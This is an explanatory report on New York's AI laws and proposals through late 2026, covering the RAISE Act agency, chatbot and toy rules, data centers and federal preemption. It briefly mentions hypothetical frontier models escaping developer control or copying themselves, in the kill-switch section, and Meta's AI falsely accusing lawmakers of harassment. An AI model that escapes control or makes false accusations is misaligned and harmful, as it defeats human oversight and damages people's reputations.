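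Coordination could not give DIGIT access to a company's records under the older laws. James can issue subpoenas when she investigates, while DIGIT would have to ask the company to cooperate or ask James for what she had found. DIGIT also could not make her take up a case. If it became convinced that a platform was harming children, its strongest options would be to refer the matter to her and to make a public statement.

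### The state's technology office

DIGIT also has no general authority over how the state government uses AI. It regulates only private developers. The Office of Information Technology Services, which runs computer systems for state agencies, sets the policy on their use of AI. The policy covers what agencies should consider when they adopt an AI tool, such as one that sorts job applications or answers questions about unemployment benefits. DIGIT's own staff would have to follow this policy if they used an AI model to summarize developers' frameworks.

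That policy has also had problems. Concourse's *NYS-P24-001 AI Governance Dashboard*, an unofficial tracker named after the policy's reference number, quotes an audit by the state comptroller, New York's chief financial watchdog. The auditors concluded that New York lacked an effective framework for governing AI, and that none of the agencies they sampled had specific procedures to test their systems for accuracy or bias. A law passed in 2025 now requires agencies to list their automated decision-making tools on their websites, according to MultiState. Such a list does not show the public whether the tools work.

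Other states have similar difficulties. A November 2026 report by an association of chief information officers, cited by StateScoop, found that at least 46 states had put someone in charge of their AI initiatives. Of the officials who responded, 56 percent had no dedicated AI budget and 75 percent called insufficient staffing a major challenge. These figures cover governments' own use of AI and don't measure how well states supervise private developers.

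DIGIT's work connects with that of New York's technology office when an agency buys a product built on a frontier model. If the model's developer reported a critical safety incident, DIGIT could pass the report to the technology office, which could warn agencies that use the model. DIGIT could not order those agencies to stop using it.

The state also has leverage as a customer that DIGIT lacks as a regulator. An agency can refuse to buy a chatbot unless the developer lets outside experts test it, shares the results and reports even failures far less serious than the RAISE Act's critical safety incidents. The agency would not need a new law to ask for these terms, though a developer that disliked them could decline the contract.

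## What became of the other proposals in the agenda?

By early December 2026, the limits on children's use of chatbots were the only one of Hochul's four sets of proposals that had clearly become law. Legislators dropped the plan for data brokers from the budget. They passed a separate bill on labels for AI-generated content, but Hochul had apparently not yet signed or vetoed it. The election rules do not seem to have passed.

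| January proposal | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Provenance data on AI-generated content | Legislature passed a labeling bill in June; no reported decision by Hochul |
| Ban on election deepfakes and false voting information | In Hochul's budget plan; no sign that it became law |
| Data broker registration and a single deletion request | Dropped from the budget |
| Limits on children's use of chatbots | Part of the budget agreement in May; a broader law followed in October |

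DIGIT gained nothing from these proposals. Hochul's budget bill, printed eight days after the January address, gave enforcement of the content labels and the children's rules to the attorney general (New York State Legislature, 2026). Only the data broker plan refers to regulations issued by an "office." Since the plan came under DFS, that office was probably DIGIT. If so, DIGIT lost its best chance to administer a second law when legislators dropped the plan.

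### Labels on AI-generated content

Part X of the budget bill, the Digital Content Provenance Act, covered images, video and audio that AI had generated or modified, but not text. A company offering such a generator to New Yorkers would have had to attach data to each file that showed:

- that AI had created or modified the content;
- the name of the company that provided the generator;
- when the company applied the data;
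- the type of device, system or service that generated the content;
- the tool that applied the data.

The company would also have had to bind this record to the file cryptographically. Typically, software computes a short code from the file's contents, adds the facts about its origin, and signs the package with a secret key. Anyone can then check who signed it and whether the file has changed since. A company would have complied by following the standard of C2PA, an industry group that develops these "content credentials," or of a similar body.

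Most viewers would not have seen the data unless they looked for it. Companies had to provide a free tool for reading it, but the person generating the content could choose whether to include a visible label. In her speech, Hochul had promised disclosures on all AI-generated images and videos, which suggests something more visible.

The bill also covered large online platforms: social media, file-sharing services, search engines, and messaging services that let a user reach more than 100 people at once. They had to detect provenance data and show it to users, and they could not knowingly strip it from uploaded files where keeping it was technically feasible. Sites that host AI models could not offer a generator they knew left out provenance data. The attorney general had to give a violator 30 days to fix the problem before going to court, where the maximum penalty was $5,000 per violation.

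The main practical objection to this approach is that a person who wants to deceive others can remove the provenance data in seconds. If someone posts an AI-generated picture of a flooded subway station, the platform can tell users that AI made it. But if another user posts a screenshot of that picture, the new file has no provenance data for the platform to detect. The reply is that most people who share a picture aren't trying to hide where it came from. Viewers would still have to learn that a picture without a label may still be AI-generated.

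The bill had other gaps. It exempted generators that existed before January 1, 2027, unless someone modified them later, and most of its duties applied only where they were "technically feasible and reasonable."

MultiState's *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing* (2026) lists labels on AI content among the measures that the legislature passed in June, after it had finished the budget. This suggests that Part X, Hochul's labeling proposal, was dropped during the budget talks. The June bill may well differ from her text.

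### Deepfakes and false voting information

It is less clear what happened to the election rules. In January, Bloomberg Law reported that Hochul also wanted data tags on AI-generated political content. Coverage of New York's AI laws in the fall, when a ban on political deepfakes would have mattered most, does not appear to list one. The ban was probably dropped during the budget talks, but its absence from press coverage is weak evidence of that and does not explain why.

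Free speech is the main objection to such a ban. The First Amendment protects political speech strongly, and in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) the Supreme Court refused to treat false statements as unprotected merely because they are false. In August 2025, a federal judge struck down a California law against deceptive election deepfakes on First Amendment grounds. Candidates can also answer a fake video with the truth, and courts generally prefer that response to censorship.

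Supporters can reply that a convincing fake released the night before an election leaves no time to rebut it. Hochul's version applied only in set periods before an election and only to deepfakes made without the subject's consent. Those limits would help the ban in court, but they might not save it if it also covered satire.

The ban on false voting information was easier to defend legally than the ban on misleading portrayals of candidates. In *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky* (2018), the Supreme Court accepted that a state may prohibit messages meant to mislead people about how to vote. A false polling date is also easier to prove than a misleading portrayal. New York may need the ban on false voting information less, because its 2022 voting rights law already allows lawsuits over deception that interferes with voting. If a single measure had combined the two bans, legal objections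 to the ban on candidate portrayals could have held up both.

### Data brokers

Hochul's data broker bill applied to businesses that knowingly collect and sell information about people with whom they have no direct relationship, such as a company that buys purchase records from several stores and resells them. The bill would generally not cover a store that sold only its own customers' records. To count as a broker, a business also had to have revenue above $25 million, deal in the data of at least 100,000 people or households a year, or get at least half its revenue from selling or sharing personal information.

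New Yorkers would have sent their deletion requests through a state portal, similar to the system California has under its Delete Act of 2023. The advertising industry opposed California's law, arguing that mass deletion would make it harder for small businesses to find customers and for companies to detect fraud. New York's bill partly addressed the fraud concern by excluding companies to the extent that federal laws on credit reporting and financial privacy already cover them. It did less for small advertisers because it was meant to make personal data harder to buy.

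It is unclear why legislators dropped the plan. The decision left New Yorkers to contact brokers one by one, and they may not be able to find out which companies hold their data.

### Children and chatbots

The limits on chatbots began as part of the Safe by Design Act, Part Y of the same bill. The act would have required platforms to check users' ages and turn off any built-in AI companion for those under 18, though a parent could turn it back on. It would also have barred strangers from privately messaging minors, seeing their posts or location, or tagging them in posts, unless a parent changed the settings. For children under 13, a parent would also have had to approve each new connection.

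The bill's age checks covered only online services that minors use and that let users create profiles, exchange messages, and either post media or build games with a digital currency. The definition generally excluded stand-alone chatbot apps and built-in homework assistants that did not simulate a continuing relationship. The Business Council of New York State's *FY 2027 One House Budget Summary* (2026) describes the checks more broadly, as a duty of all online platforms operating in the state.

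Age checks raise a privacy objection because a platform cannot identify its young users without also checking adults. The bill let platforms reuse an earlier age check and generally required them to delete the information immediately. These provisions would reduce the risk of a leak, but adults would still have to prove their age to someone.

On May 7, Governor Hochul's office (2026) announced a budget agreement that included measures to protect children online from predators and AI chatbots. The legislature may have changed the January text before adopting it.

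A second law, which Hochul signed on October 28, went further by banning a dozen kinds of "unsafe AI companion features" in conversations with users under 18 (Levy, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, Associated Press, 2026). Among other things, it bars companion chatbots from posing as human or as a child's romantic partner. Hochul said there had been "too many tragic incidents that should have been stopped" (Gioino, *'As New York’s mom Governor, I’m taking action'*, 2026). Common Sense Media, a group that campaigns for children's online safety, had called the bill's passage in June a model for other states (*It was a pretty good year for regulating AI in New York*, Route Fifty, 2026).

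This law is closer to what Hochul promised in her January speech than her own bill was, because it regulates companion chatbots whether or not they are built into social platforms. The attorney general can sue from January 1, 2027, and the possible penalties include damages, destruction of data and a shutdown of the chatbot. The RAISE Act mentions no comparable remedy, so New York has a clearer legal route to shutting down a chatbot that harms children than a frontier model that escapes its developer's control.

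California chose a different method in September. Levy reports that its new law requires chatbot developers to assess the risks to children, show how they tried to remove those risks and submit to an independent audit. New York's list of banned features gives companies clearer instructions, but it might not cover a new kind of harm. California's approach can adapt more easily, though it depends on the quality of the assessments and audits.

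### A five-year ban on chatbot toys

Hochul's January proposals did not include a ban on chatbot toys. Assembly member Rebecca Kassay and three colleagues introduced a bill to ban them on April 24, according to its text from the New York State Legislature. Gounardes sponsored the proposal in the Senate, which passed it on June 2. In the New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes’ Moratorium on AI Chatbot Toys Passes State Senate* (2026), he compared the toys to Talky Tina, the doll in a 1963 episode of *The Twilight Zone*.

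Hochul signed the ban on AI chatbot toys on November 24, 2026. Hughes (2026), in *Sale of AI-enabled children's toys to be banned in NY*, quotes her complaint that some toys were "saying harmful things, planting ideas" and engaging in explicit talk. The law bars companies from making, distributing or selling toys with built-in, internet-connected chatbots for five years. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $15,000 a day, according to *Hochul signs five-year ban on AI chatbot toys in New York* (2026), a staff report by FingerLakes1. The ban starts 90 days after the signing, which works out to February 22, 2027, so stores could still sell the toys over the holidays.

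The ban covers even toys that a careful company has tested well, but its time limit makes this easier to defend. Legislators will have to decide by early 2032 whether to renew the ban or replace it with safety standards, and by then they should know more about how such toys affect young children.

### The pause on data centers

In January, Hochul talked about the electricity that data centers use. The legislature took up the issue in June. *New York lawmakers pass first-in-nation data center moratorium* (French, 2026) describes a "sweeping measure" that combined a one-year halt on permits for large new data centers with other rules, including protections for households.

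On July 14, before the bill reached her desk, Hochul ordered her own one-year pause on large data centers (Hughes, *Hochul puts one-year pause on large data centers in New York State*, 2026). The order covers "hyperscale" centers, which typically hold thousands of servers (ABC News, *New York Gov. Kathy Hochul to sign moratorium on data centers*, 2026). State officials are meant to use the year to write guidelines that protect residents and the environment, CBS News reported.

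An executive order was quick, and Hochul kept control over its terms. But she can withdraw it at any time, and it will expire in July 2027 unless it is extended. Only the legislature could revoke the rules in its bill. On December 2, lawmakers and environmental advocates were still pressing her to sign the bill. *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far* (Dalban, 2026) reports that Senator Kristen Gonzalez, a Queens Democrat, spoke at a rally that day.

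The pause mainly affects power demand, land and local residents, so it belongs more to energy policy than to DIGIT's safety work. It does little to control AI itself, because a developer can train a model in Texas and serve New Yorkers from Virginia, and the pause does not change what the model may do.

### A veto and the bills still undecided

In November, Hochul announced her first notable rejection of an AI bill, which would have required every generative AI system to display a clear notice that its output might be inaccurate. Gonzalez and Assembly member Clyde Vanel introduced the bill after Meta's AI falsely claimed in 2024 that several state lawmakers, including both of them, had been accused of sexual harassment. According to *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (Campbell, 2026), the bill passed the legislature almost unanimously.

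Hochul objected that the bill took an "inflexible one-size-fits-all approach" and would cover artistic work that nobody expects to be factual, which might violate free speech protections. Trade groups representing OpenAI, Meta and other technology companies had raised constitutional concerns, and Netflix and the Motion Picture Association lobbied her on the bill. Vanel replied that he had worked with the industry on flexible wording. He hopes to reach a compromise with Hochul in 2027.

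Her objection has some force, because a warning about accuracy makes sense when a chatbot answers a medical question but not when a program draws a dragon. Yet Hochul could have sought a chapter amendment limiting the notice to factual answers. *Full list* (Clark, 2026) reports that she negotiated chapter amendments for at least five of the 61 bills she decided in that batch. The legislature could override the veto with a two-thirds vote in each house, but it last overrode a governor in 2006.

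The data center bill was still pending in early December. MultiState also lists June bills on the disclosure of training data and on surveillance pricing, the use of personal data to set individual prices. Another bill would require reports on jobs that AI has eliminated, added or left unfilled. Hochul has until the end of the year to act on the bills from the 2026 session.

### AI in the governor's race

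Hochul ran for re-election in November against Bruce Blakeman, the Republican executive of Nassau County on Long Island. She made the data center pause a main theme and released an advertisement about it in September (Krichevsky, 2026, *Hochul runs on halting data centers in new ad*). Campbell writes that polls showed voters in New York and elsewhere were deeply skeptical of data centers.

Hochul won in what City & State called a landslide. Restricting data centers did not stop her from winning, but the result does not show that the policy was the reason she won. A margin that large usually has several causes, and a vote for governor is a poor measure of opinion on one policy.

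The campaign may have influenced the timing of Hochul's decisions more than their content. MultiState had suggested that she might sign popular bills before the election and leave controversial ones until later. She signed the chatbot law six days before the election and vetoed the accuracy warnings about two weeks after it. The toy ban fits this pattern less well, since it was also popular and she could have signed it before the election. *Here's where key legislation stands with Gov. Kathy Hochul* (Lewis, 2026) covers the other bills on her desk as of November 9.

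### A "kill switch" and the plans for 2027

On November 24, Hochul said she would include a package of AI proposals in her January 2027 State of the State address (Clark, 2026, *Hochul eyes AI in her 2027 policy agenda*). *AI regulation will be a key topic in State of the State* (Wilson, 2026) reports that she intends to continue regulating the industry. Neither the budget nor the role of DIGIT in this package is known yet.

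On September 21, when she introduced DIGIT's deputy director, Hochul raised the idea of a "kill switch," a way to shut down a dangerous AI system. Clark (2026), in *AI 'kill switches' and the TERMINATOR Act*, reports that she described it as something the state could consider next. Edwards (2026), in *Governor Hochul Now Thinks NY May Need a 'Kill Switch' for AI*, wrote that the suggestion followed California's lead. In 2024, California's legislature passed a related bill, SB 1047, that would have required developers of the largest models to be able to fully shut down the copies under their control, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

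A New York law could either require developers to build and test a shutdown mechanism but let them decide when to use it, or let the state order a shutdown. The first option is much easier to write, and many companies would probably want such a mechanism anyway. The second would require clear rules on when the state may order a shutdown and a quick way for the company to appeal.

State officials would also need to learn of a danger quickly. The RAISE Act's 72-hour deadline for reports to DIGIT is too long for an emergency in which a model is copying itself or attacking computer systems. To use a shutdown power in time, the state would need a shorter reporting deadline and round-the-clock staff at DIGIT.

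If a developer publishes a model's weights, or a thief steals them, other people can run the model on their own machines, and the developer can't shut it down there. A sudden shutdown could also do harm if hospitals or utilities depended on the model. Both problems are reasons to plan shutdowns carefully and to rely on other safeguards as well, but they don't undermine the case for requiring a developer to be able to stop a model on its own computers.

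Legislators have their own plans to add to the RAISE Act. Clark reports that, besides the proposed second RAISE Act, a bill called the TERMINATOR Act would extend the safeguards due in January in several significant ways. Its supporters can expect resistance from developers, who will have had little time to comply with the original act before the legislature starts debating changes.

### How much more regulation?

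Gonzalez has been among the most active advocates of further rules. In *New York still needs more AI regulation* (Gonzalez, 2026), published on October 13, she urged Hochul to sign the bills on chatbots and data centers. Hochul signed the chatbot bill 15 days later, then vetoed Gonzalez's own bill on accuracy warnings and left the data center bill undecided.

That vetoed bill illustrates the case for rules. ChatGPT already warns users that it can make mistakes, while Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, had its warning in the terms of service rather than on the screen where users type, according to Campbell. Voluntary warnings therefore protect only some users, and a company that wants to look more reliable than its rivals has a reason to hide them. Gonzalez has also experienced the harm, as one of the lawmakers whom Meta's AI falsely described.

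The business case against more rules is strongest where a bill is broad. A company can't easily comply with a law that treats a search assistant and a film studio's image generator alike, and it may withdraw a harmless product to avoid a lawsuit. Complying with each new law's definitions, age checks and start date also costs a small company proportionately more than it costs Meta. A strict data center law could send construction jobs and tax revenue to other states without reducing the total amount of computing.

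The cost argument is much weaker against the accuracy notice, since adding a line of text to a screen is cheap and some of the largest companies already do it. Whether a data center is a good deal for the state depends partly on who pays for the extra power lines and generation. If households would pay much of that cost through their electricity bills, a project that benefits its developer can still be a bad deal for the state.

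## Can the federal government override New York's AI laws?

Congress can override New York's AI laws, but by early December 2026 it had apparently passed no bill to do so. President Trump cannot cancel a state law by himself. In a December 2025 executive order, he directed federal agencies to work against state AI laws, but a year later their efforts had not stopped the RAISE Act. Companies can also challenge the act in court, where its most vulnerable provision is probably the duty to publish assessments of catastrophic risk.

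### The order of December 2025

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025, eight days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act. *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the order's text in the Federal Register, says that state AI laws create "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes," that some force companies to build ideological bias into their models, and that some regulate conduct outside the state. It calls for a single "minimally burdensome" national standard instead.

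The order gives six main instructions. Only the Justice Department had met its deadline by June 22, 2026, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a group that favors limited regulation of business.

| Instruction | Deadline | Known result |
|---|---|---|
| The attorney general creates an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws | January 10, 2026 | Created January 9 |
| The Commerce Department publishes a list of "onerous" state AI laws | March 11, 2026 | Not published by June 22, and no sign of it since |
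| Commerce bars states with listed laws from some federal broadband money | March 11, 2026 | Not published by June 22, and no sign of it since |
| The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) explains when federal law overrides state rules that alter AI models' truthful output | March 11, 2026 | Missed the deadline |
| The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) considers a federal disclosure standard for AI models | 90 days after the Commerce list | No deadline until Commerce publishes its list |
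| White House advisers recommend legislation to override state laws | None | Framework published in March 2026 |

Two of these instructions could easily apply to the RAISE Act, because most of what New York requires from developers is reporting and disclosure. Commerce must list any state law that may compel AI developers to disclose or report information in a way that violates the First Amendment. The FCC must consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard that would override conflicting state laws.

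Trump also listed subjects that the recommended legislation must leave to the states: child safety, computing and data center infrastructure, and state governments' own use of AI. New York's rules on children's feeds and chatbots fit the exception for child safety. Hochul's pause on data centers is less clearly protected, since the order lets the advisers propose general reforms to permitting. Frontier model safety is not on the list, although the advisers may add topics.

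These exceptions limit only what the White House may recommend to Congress. They don't stop the task force from suing over a child safety law.

### Why an order is not enough

The Constitution makes federal statutes and treaties superior to state law. An executive order is an instruction to the president's own officials. It can override a state law only if it rests on a power that Congress or the Constitution gives the president, and no statute lets him set aside state AI laws. Trump's request for new legislation reflects that limit.

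A state law can lose its force in three main ways. Congress can pass a statute that overrides it. A federal agency can adopt a conflicting rule, if Congress has authorized the agency to regulate the subject. Or a court can find that the state law violates the Constitution or conflicts with federal law.

An article on Mondaq, a website that publishes law firms' analyses, describes a sequence in which Commerce refers a state law to the task force, the Justice Department sues, and a judge grants an injunction. Companies must keep obeying the state law until the injunction is granted. The executive order also lets the task force challenge laws that Commerce has not listed, so the process is slightly more flexible than the article suggests.

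Even an injunction might have a narrow effect. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court held that federal judges generally cannot extend an injunction beyond what the parties who sued need. If one developer won an injunction against the RAISE Act, New York might still be able to enforce the act against other developers until a higher court ruled.

### What the agencies have done

Two Republican members of Congress, Gabe Evans and Nick Langworthy, who represents a district in western New York, asked Commerce to consider New York's law. Their letter of February 19, 2026, raised concerns about Colorado's AI law and the RAISE Act (*Reps. Gabe Evans and Nick Langworthy send letter*, Office of Rep. Gabe Evans, 2026). They wrote five weeks before the final text of the RAISE Act became law, when the much stricter June version was still formally the law.

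The law firm Baker Botts, in *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape*, also named the RAISE Act and California's SB 53 among the laws Commerce might list. But Commerce has not published a list, so New York has no federal designation to contest.

The threatened broadband money comes from a $42 billion program that Congress created in 2021. New York's share is about $665 million. The order would withhold only "non-deployment" funds, the money left after a state has paid to build networks, and only as far as federal law allows. New York could argue that Congress never made the money conditional on a state's AI policy. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court allowed Congress to attach conditions to federal money, but required them to be clear and related to the program's purpose.

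Under the order, agencies must also determine whether they can attach a similar condition to other grants. A state with an AI law that conflicts with the order would have to agree not to enforce that law while receiving the money. Hochul could not easily make that promise for the RAISE Act, because Attorney General Letitia James brings the lawsuits under the act and does not answer to her.

The FCC would have difficulty persuading a court in New York that it can override the state's AI laws. It regulates communications by wire and radio, and Congress has not clearly given it authority over AI models. In *New York State Telecommunications Association v. James* (2024), the federal appeals court in Manhattan held that the FCC could not block a state law on broadband prices after giving up its own power to regulate them. A federal trial judge in New York would have to follow that decision, and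 would probably ask the FCC to identify a statute that lets it regulate AI developers.

The FTC's assignment matters less for the RAISE Act, which does not tell developers what their models may output. In July, the administration proposed action against state AI laws it considered ideological, according to *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026). The proposal singled out a Colorado law on "algorithmic discrimination" that the state had already repealed.

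### The lawsuits

*Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), a memo from the attorney general to Justice Department employees, set up the task force on January 9. The task force does not appear to have sued over the RAISE Act. The department has instead supported xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, in cases against two other states.

The first case concerned Colorado's law, which would have required developers and users of certain AI systems to guard against discrimination in decisions about people. xAI sued on April 9, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s Algorithmic Discrimination Law*. The Justice Department asked to join about two weeks later, arguing that the law violated the Constitution's equal protection guarantee by making companies prevent unintentional differences between groups while exempting some discrimination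 meant to promote diversity.

That argument doesn't apply to New York's RAISE Act, which contains no rules on discrimination. Colorado's law was also the only state law Trump named in his order, as Axios pointed out in *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* notes that the department's statement did not mention the task force, nor did its complaint mention effects on interstate commerce. The department therefore did not test the interstate commerce argument, which it would most likely need against a frontier safety law.

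Colorado's repeal left the court with little to decide. Federal pressure may have contributed to the repeal, but Colorado legislators had already postponed the law in 2025, before Trump signed his order.

xAI's second case, filed on July 27, concerned a Minnesota ban on AI tools that make realistic nude images from pictures of clothed people. The ban carries a penalty of $500,000 per violation. xAI argued that it violated the First Amendment, and the Justice Department filed in support, as Constantin (2026) reports in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*.

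On September 4, the judge refused to block the Minnesota law. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* explains that the judge relied mainly on xAI's delay of nearly three months after the governor signed the law and on the lack of irreparable harm. xAI has appealed.

The ruling does not bind judges in New York, but it is a warning to developers. A company that waited until late December to ask for an emergency order against the RAISE Act would have to explain the nine-month delay after Hochul signed the final text.

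### Bills in Congress

Congress could pass a law that explicitly overrides state AI laws, but it has struggled to agree on one. In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing many state AI laws as part of a budget bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Supporters tried again that December through the annual defense bill and failed.

The White House's legislative framework, published in March 2026, recommended that Congress stop states from regulating the development of AI but let them keep general laws on subjects such as fraud and child protection. The framework has no legal force. If Congress followed it, the RAISE Act would be more vulnerable than New York's rules on children's chatbots.

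On June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill. It would bar states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years (Law360, *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). In return, federal law would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. The bill would also write existing federal AI programs into law (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*).

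The draft would probably suspend much of the RAISE Act. Developers could argue that the whole act targets development, since it applies only to companies that train frontier models. New York could reply that transparency reports concern a model's release and that incident reports may concern events long after training. If the developers won, DIGIT would have almost nothing to do, because the legislature has given it no other law to administer. DFS would also find it hard to justify charging developers for an act it could not enforce.

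Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group complained the draft did too little to counter the dangers of advanced AI. A person can support a national standard and still think the draft's federal protections are too weak to replace the states' laws.

Senators were negotiating a stronger bill in September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would override state AI laws but give AI companies a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid harm, and let the federal government block unsafe models. New Yorkers could therefore lose the RAISE Act but gain a protection similar to its former ban on risky releases.

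These were two of many proposals. Members of both chambers had introduced dozens of bills to regulate AI or help the industry grow, according to Bullis (2026) in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*.

Neither the House draft nor the Senate draft appears to have become law by early December. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed when its term ends on January 3, 2027, two days after the RAISE Act takes effect, will expire and have to be reintroduced. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) predicts that the November midterm elections won't end the patchwork of state laws but could lead to a federal standard and tougher oversight. This is plausible because Democrats have generally wanted stronger federal rules in exchange for limits on the states, but most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and the president's signature.

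### Does the act conflict with federal law?

Without a new federal statute, a challenger would have to show that the RAISE Act conflicts with existing federal law. Courts find a conflict when a company cannot obey both laws, or when the state law seriously obstructs what Congress wanted to achieve.

Neither test helps a challenger much today. No federal statute sets safety duties for frontier models, so the RAISE Act has little to contradict. The act also lets developers redact published documents to protect national security or comply with other laws, which prevents some conflicts.

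In *Kansas v. Garcia* (2020), the Supreme Court held that the enforcement priorities of federal officials do not displace state law. The Justice Department, like any challenger, would therefore have to show that the act conflicts with federal law itself, not just that it obstructs the president's policy of minimal regulation.

A more ambitious version of the argument relies on the wide authority courts give presidents in foreign affairs, since Trump describes AI as a race with foreign adversaries. In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), the Supreme Court struck down a California law that made insurers disclose policies they had sold in Europe before and during the Nazi era. The justices found that the law interfered with the president's agreements with foreign governments on settling claims from that period.

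*Garamendi* is an uncomfortable precedent for New York because it also concerned a state disclosure law. But the decision depended on specific international agreements, and the Court described such cases as a narrow group in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). A general wish to stay ahead of China is much less specific than those agreements. The argument for preemption would be stronger if the president made an international agreement on how countries should regulate frontier AI.

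### Does it burden interstate commerce too much?

The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce among the states. Courts have long inferred from this that states may not discriminate against out-of-state businesses or burden interstate trade too heavily, even when Congress has passed no law on the subject. Lawyers call this limit the dormant Commerce Clause.

In *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) argue that many state AI bills, including proposals in New York and California, risk exceeding this limit because they can impose costs far outside the state that greatly exceed the benefits inside it. They wrote for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. When the article was published in September 2025, New York's bill still contained the ban on risky releases and fines of up to $30 million, so their objection has less force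 against the final act.

The main Supreme Court precedent on this question favors New York. *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) concerned a California ban on selling pork from pigs raised in very tight confinement, even if the farm was in another state. California imports nearly all its pork, so farmers in other states bore most of the cost. All nine justices rejected the producers' argument that a state law is almost automatically invalid if its practical effect is to control business outside the state.

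The producers also lost their other argument, but more narrowly. Under *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), a court can strike down a law that treats everyone alike if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. Five justices voted to dismiss the producers' case, for differing reasons, while four thought the producers had described a large enough burden for the case to continue. Six justices accepted that courts could still weigh burdens against benefits in at least some cases of this kind.

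A developer could therefore bring a balancing claim against the RAISE Act, but it would have trouble proving a heavy burden. The act mostly requires frontier developers to write, publish and send documents, whereas pork producers had to rebuild barns or give up a large market. Several large developers also published similar frameworks before any state required them. New York can point to a serious local benefit too, since a catastrophe caused by a model trained in California could kill New Yorkers.

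The claim would be strongest against the requirement to submit quarterly summaries of risk from in-house use. A company in San Francisco may have to tell New York about a model that only its own employees in San Francisco use. New York could answer that harm from weapons or cyberattacks can cross state borders, but its connection to a company's in-house use in another state is weaker than its connection to a product sold to its residents.

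The act exempts academic research in New York but doesn't expressly exempt a university such as Stanford, which creates a separate legal problem. Courts are much harsher on laws that favor local institutions than on laws that burden everyone equally. A court probably wouldn't strike down the act on this ground, because universities don't normally compete with large AI companies and training a frontier model costs more than most universities could afford. A court could also fix the problem by extending or removing the exemption.

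The differing state deadlines also don't create a direct contradiction, since a company that meets New York's deadline for reporting an incident also meets California's. The harder question is how much the laws of many states may cost together. Judges normally examine one law at a time, so Congress is better placed to deal with that cost.

### Can New York make companies describe their risks?

The First Amendment limits the government's power to force people and companies to speak, as well as its power to silence them. The RAISE Act works mainly by requiring disclosure, so the claim that it compels speech is the most serious constitutional argument against it.

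Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a state can usually make a business disclose factual, uncontroversial information about its own products or services if the requirement is reasonable and not too burdensome. Courts often require a much stronger justification when a law makes a company express an opinion or take a position on a disputed subject.

New York's algorithmic pricing law requires a notice telling customers that an algorithm used their personal data to set a price. The National Retail Federation, a trade group, sued over the notice. In October 2025, Judge Jed Rakoff of the federal trial court in Manhattan dismissed the suit, finding that the notice was factual.

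The National Retail Federation appealed the dismissal and filed its brief in January 2026 (*NRF v. James Appellants brief and special appendix*, 2026). The New York Attorney General defended the dismissal in February (*Brief for Appellee*, 2026). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, also filed a brief arguing that the law unconstitutionally compels speech (*National Retail Federation v. James*, 2025). The appeals court appears not to have ruled as of early December 2026. If the retailers won, companies would have a new argument against mandatory notices in New York, even short ones.

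Other recent decisions give each side something to use:

- In August 2026, the same appeals court unanimously struck down a New York City law that made food delivery apps give restaurants their customers' names and contact details. The judges objected that the apps had to disclose information about customers, and not simply about their own services, according to Reuters' *NYC law on sharing food delivery apps’ data unconstitutional* (2026).
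- That month, a federal judge rejected the social network X's challenge to a New York law requiring platforms to disclose details of their policies on moderating content, as Law360's *X Loses Challenge To NY Social Media Disclosure Law* reports.
- On September 29, Judge Valerie Caproni temporarily blocked part of a New York law against setting rents with certain software. Devlin (2026), in *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up a First Amendment Test*, explains that she treated the software's rent recommendations as commercial speech but called the decision a "close call."

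The delivery ruling is less of a threat to the RAISE Act than it may appear, because the act requires developers to disclose information about their own models and procedures. The ruling on X's challenge helps New York more directly. Caproni's decision matters most for laws that restrict what software tells people. It could help a company challenge limits on chatbot conversations, but the RAISE Act contains no such limits.

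A California case is a more worrying precedent for New York. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the federal appeals court for the western states blocked a state requirement that online businesses assess how their services might harm children and describe how they would reduce the risks. The judges found that the requirement forced companies to give opinions on a controversial subject. A summary of catastrophic risk from a new model resembles such an assessment, since experts disagree about how likely these risks are and how to measure them.

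Some parts of the act are therefore much more vulnerable to a free speech challenge than others. A company could hardly object to giving its address, its owners or a model's release date. Incident reports also mostly state facts, and they go to a regulator in confidence. The published framework and the risk summaries are more vulnerable because they require a company to explain its judgments about disputed dangers. If a court struck down those parts, it could leave registration and incident reporting in place.

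New York has a reasonable defense of the parts more open to challenge. The act does not make a company say that its models are dangerous. Each developer chooses its own thresholds and may report that it found no serious risk. New York can also argue that the framework is a factual account of the company's procedures, like a factory's safety plan. That argument is weaker for the risk summaries, which must include the results of the company's assessments.

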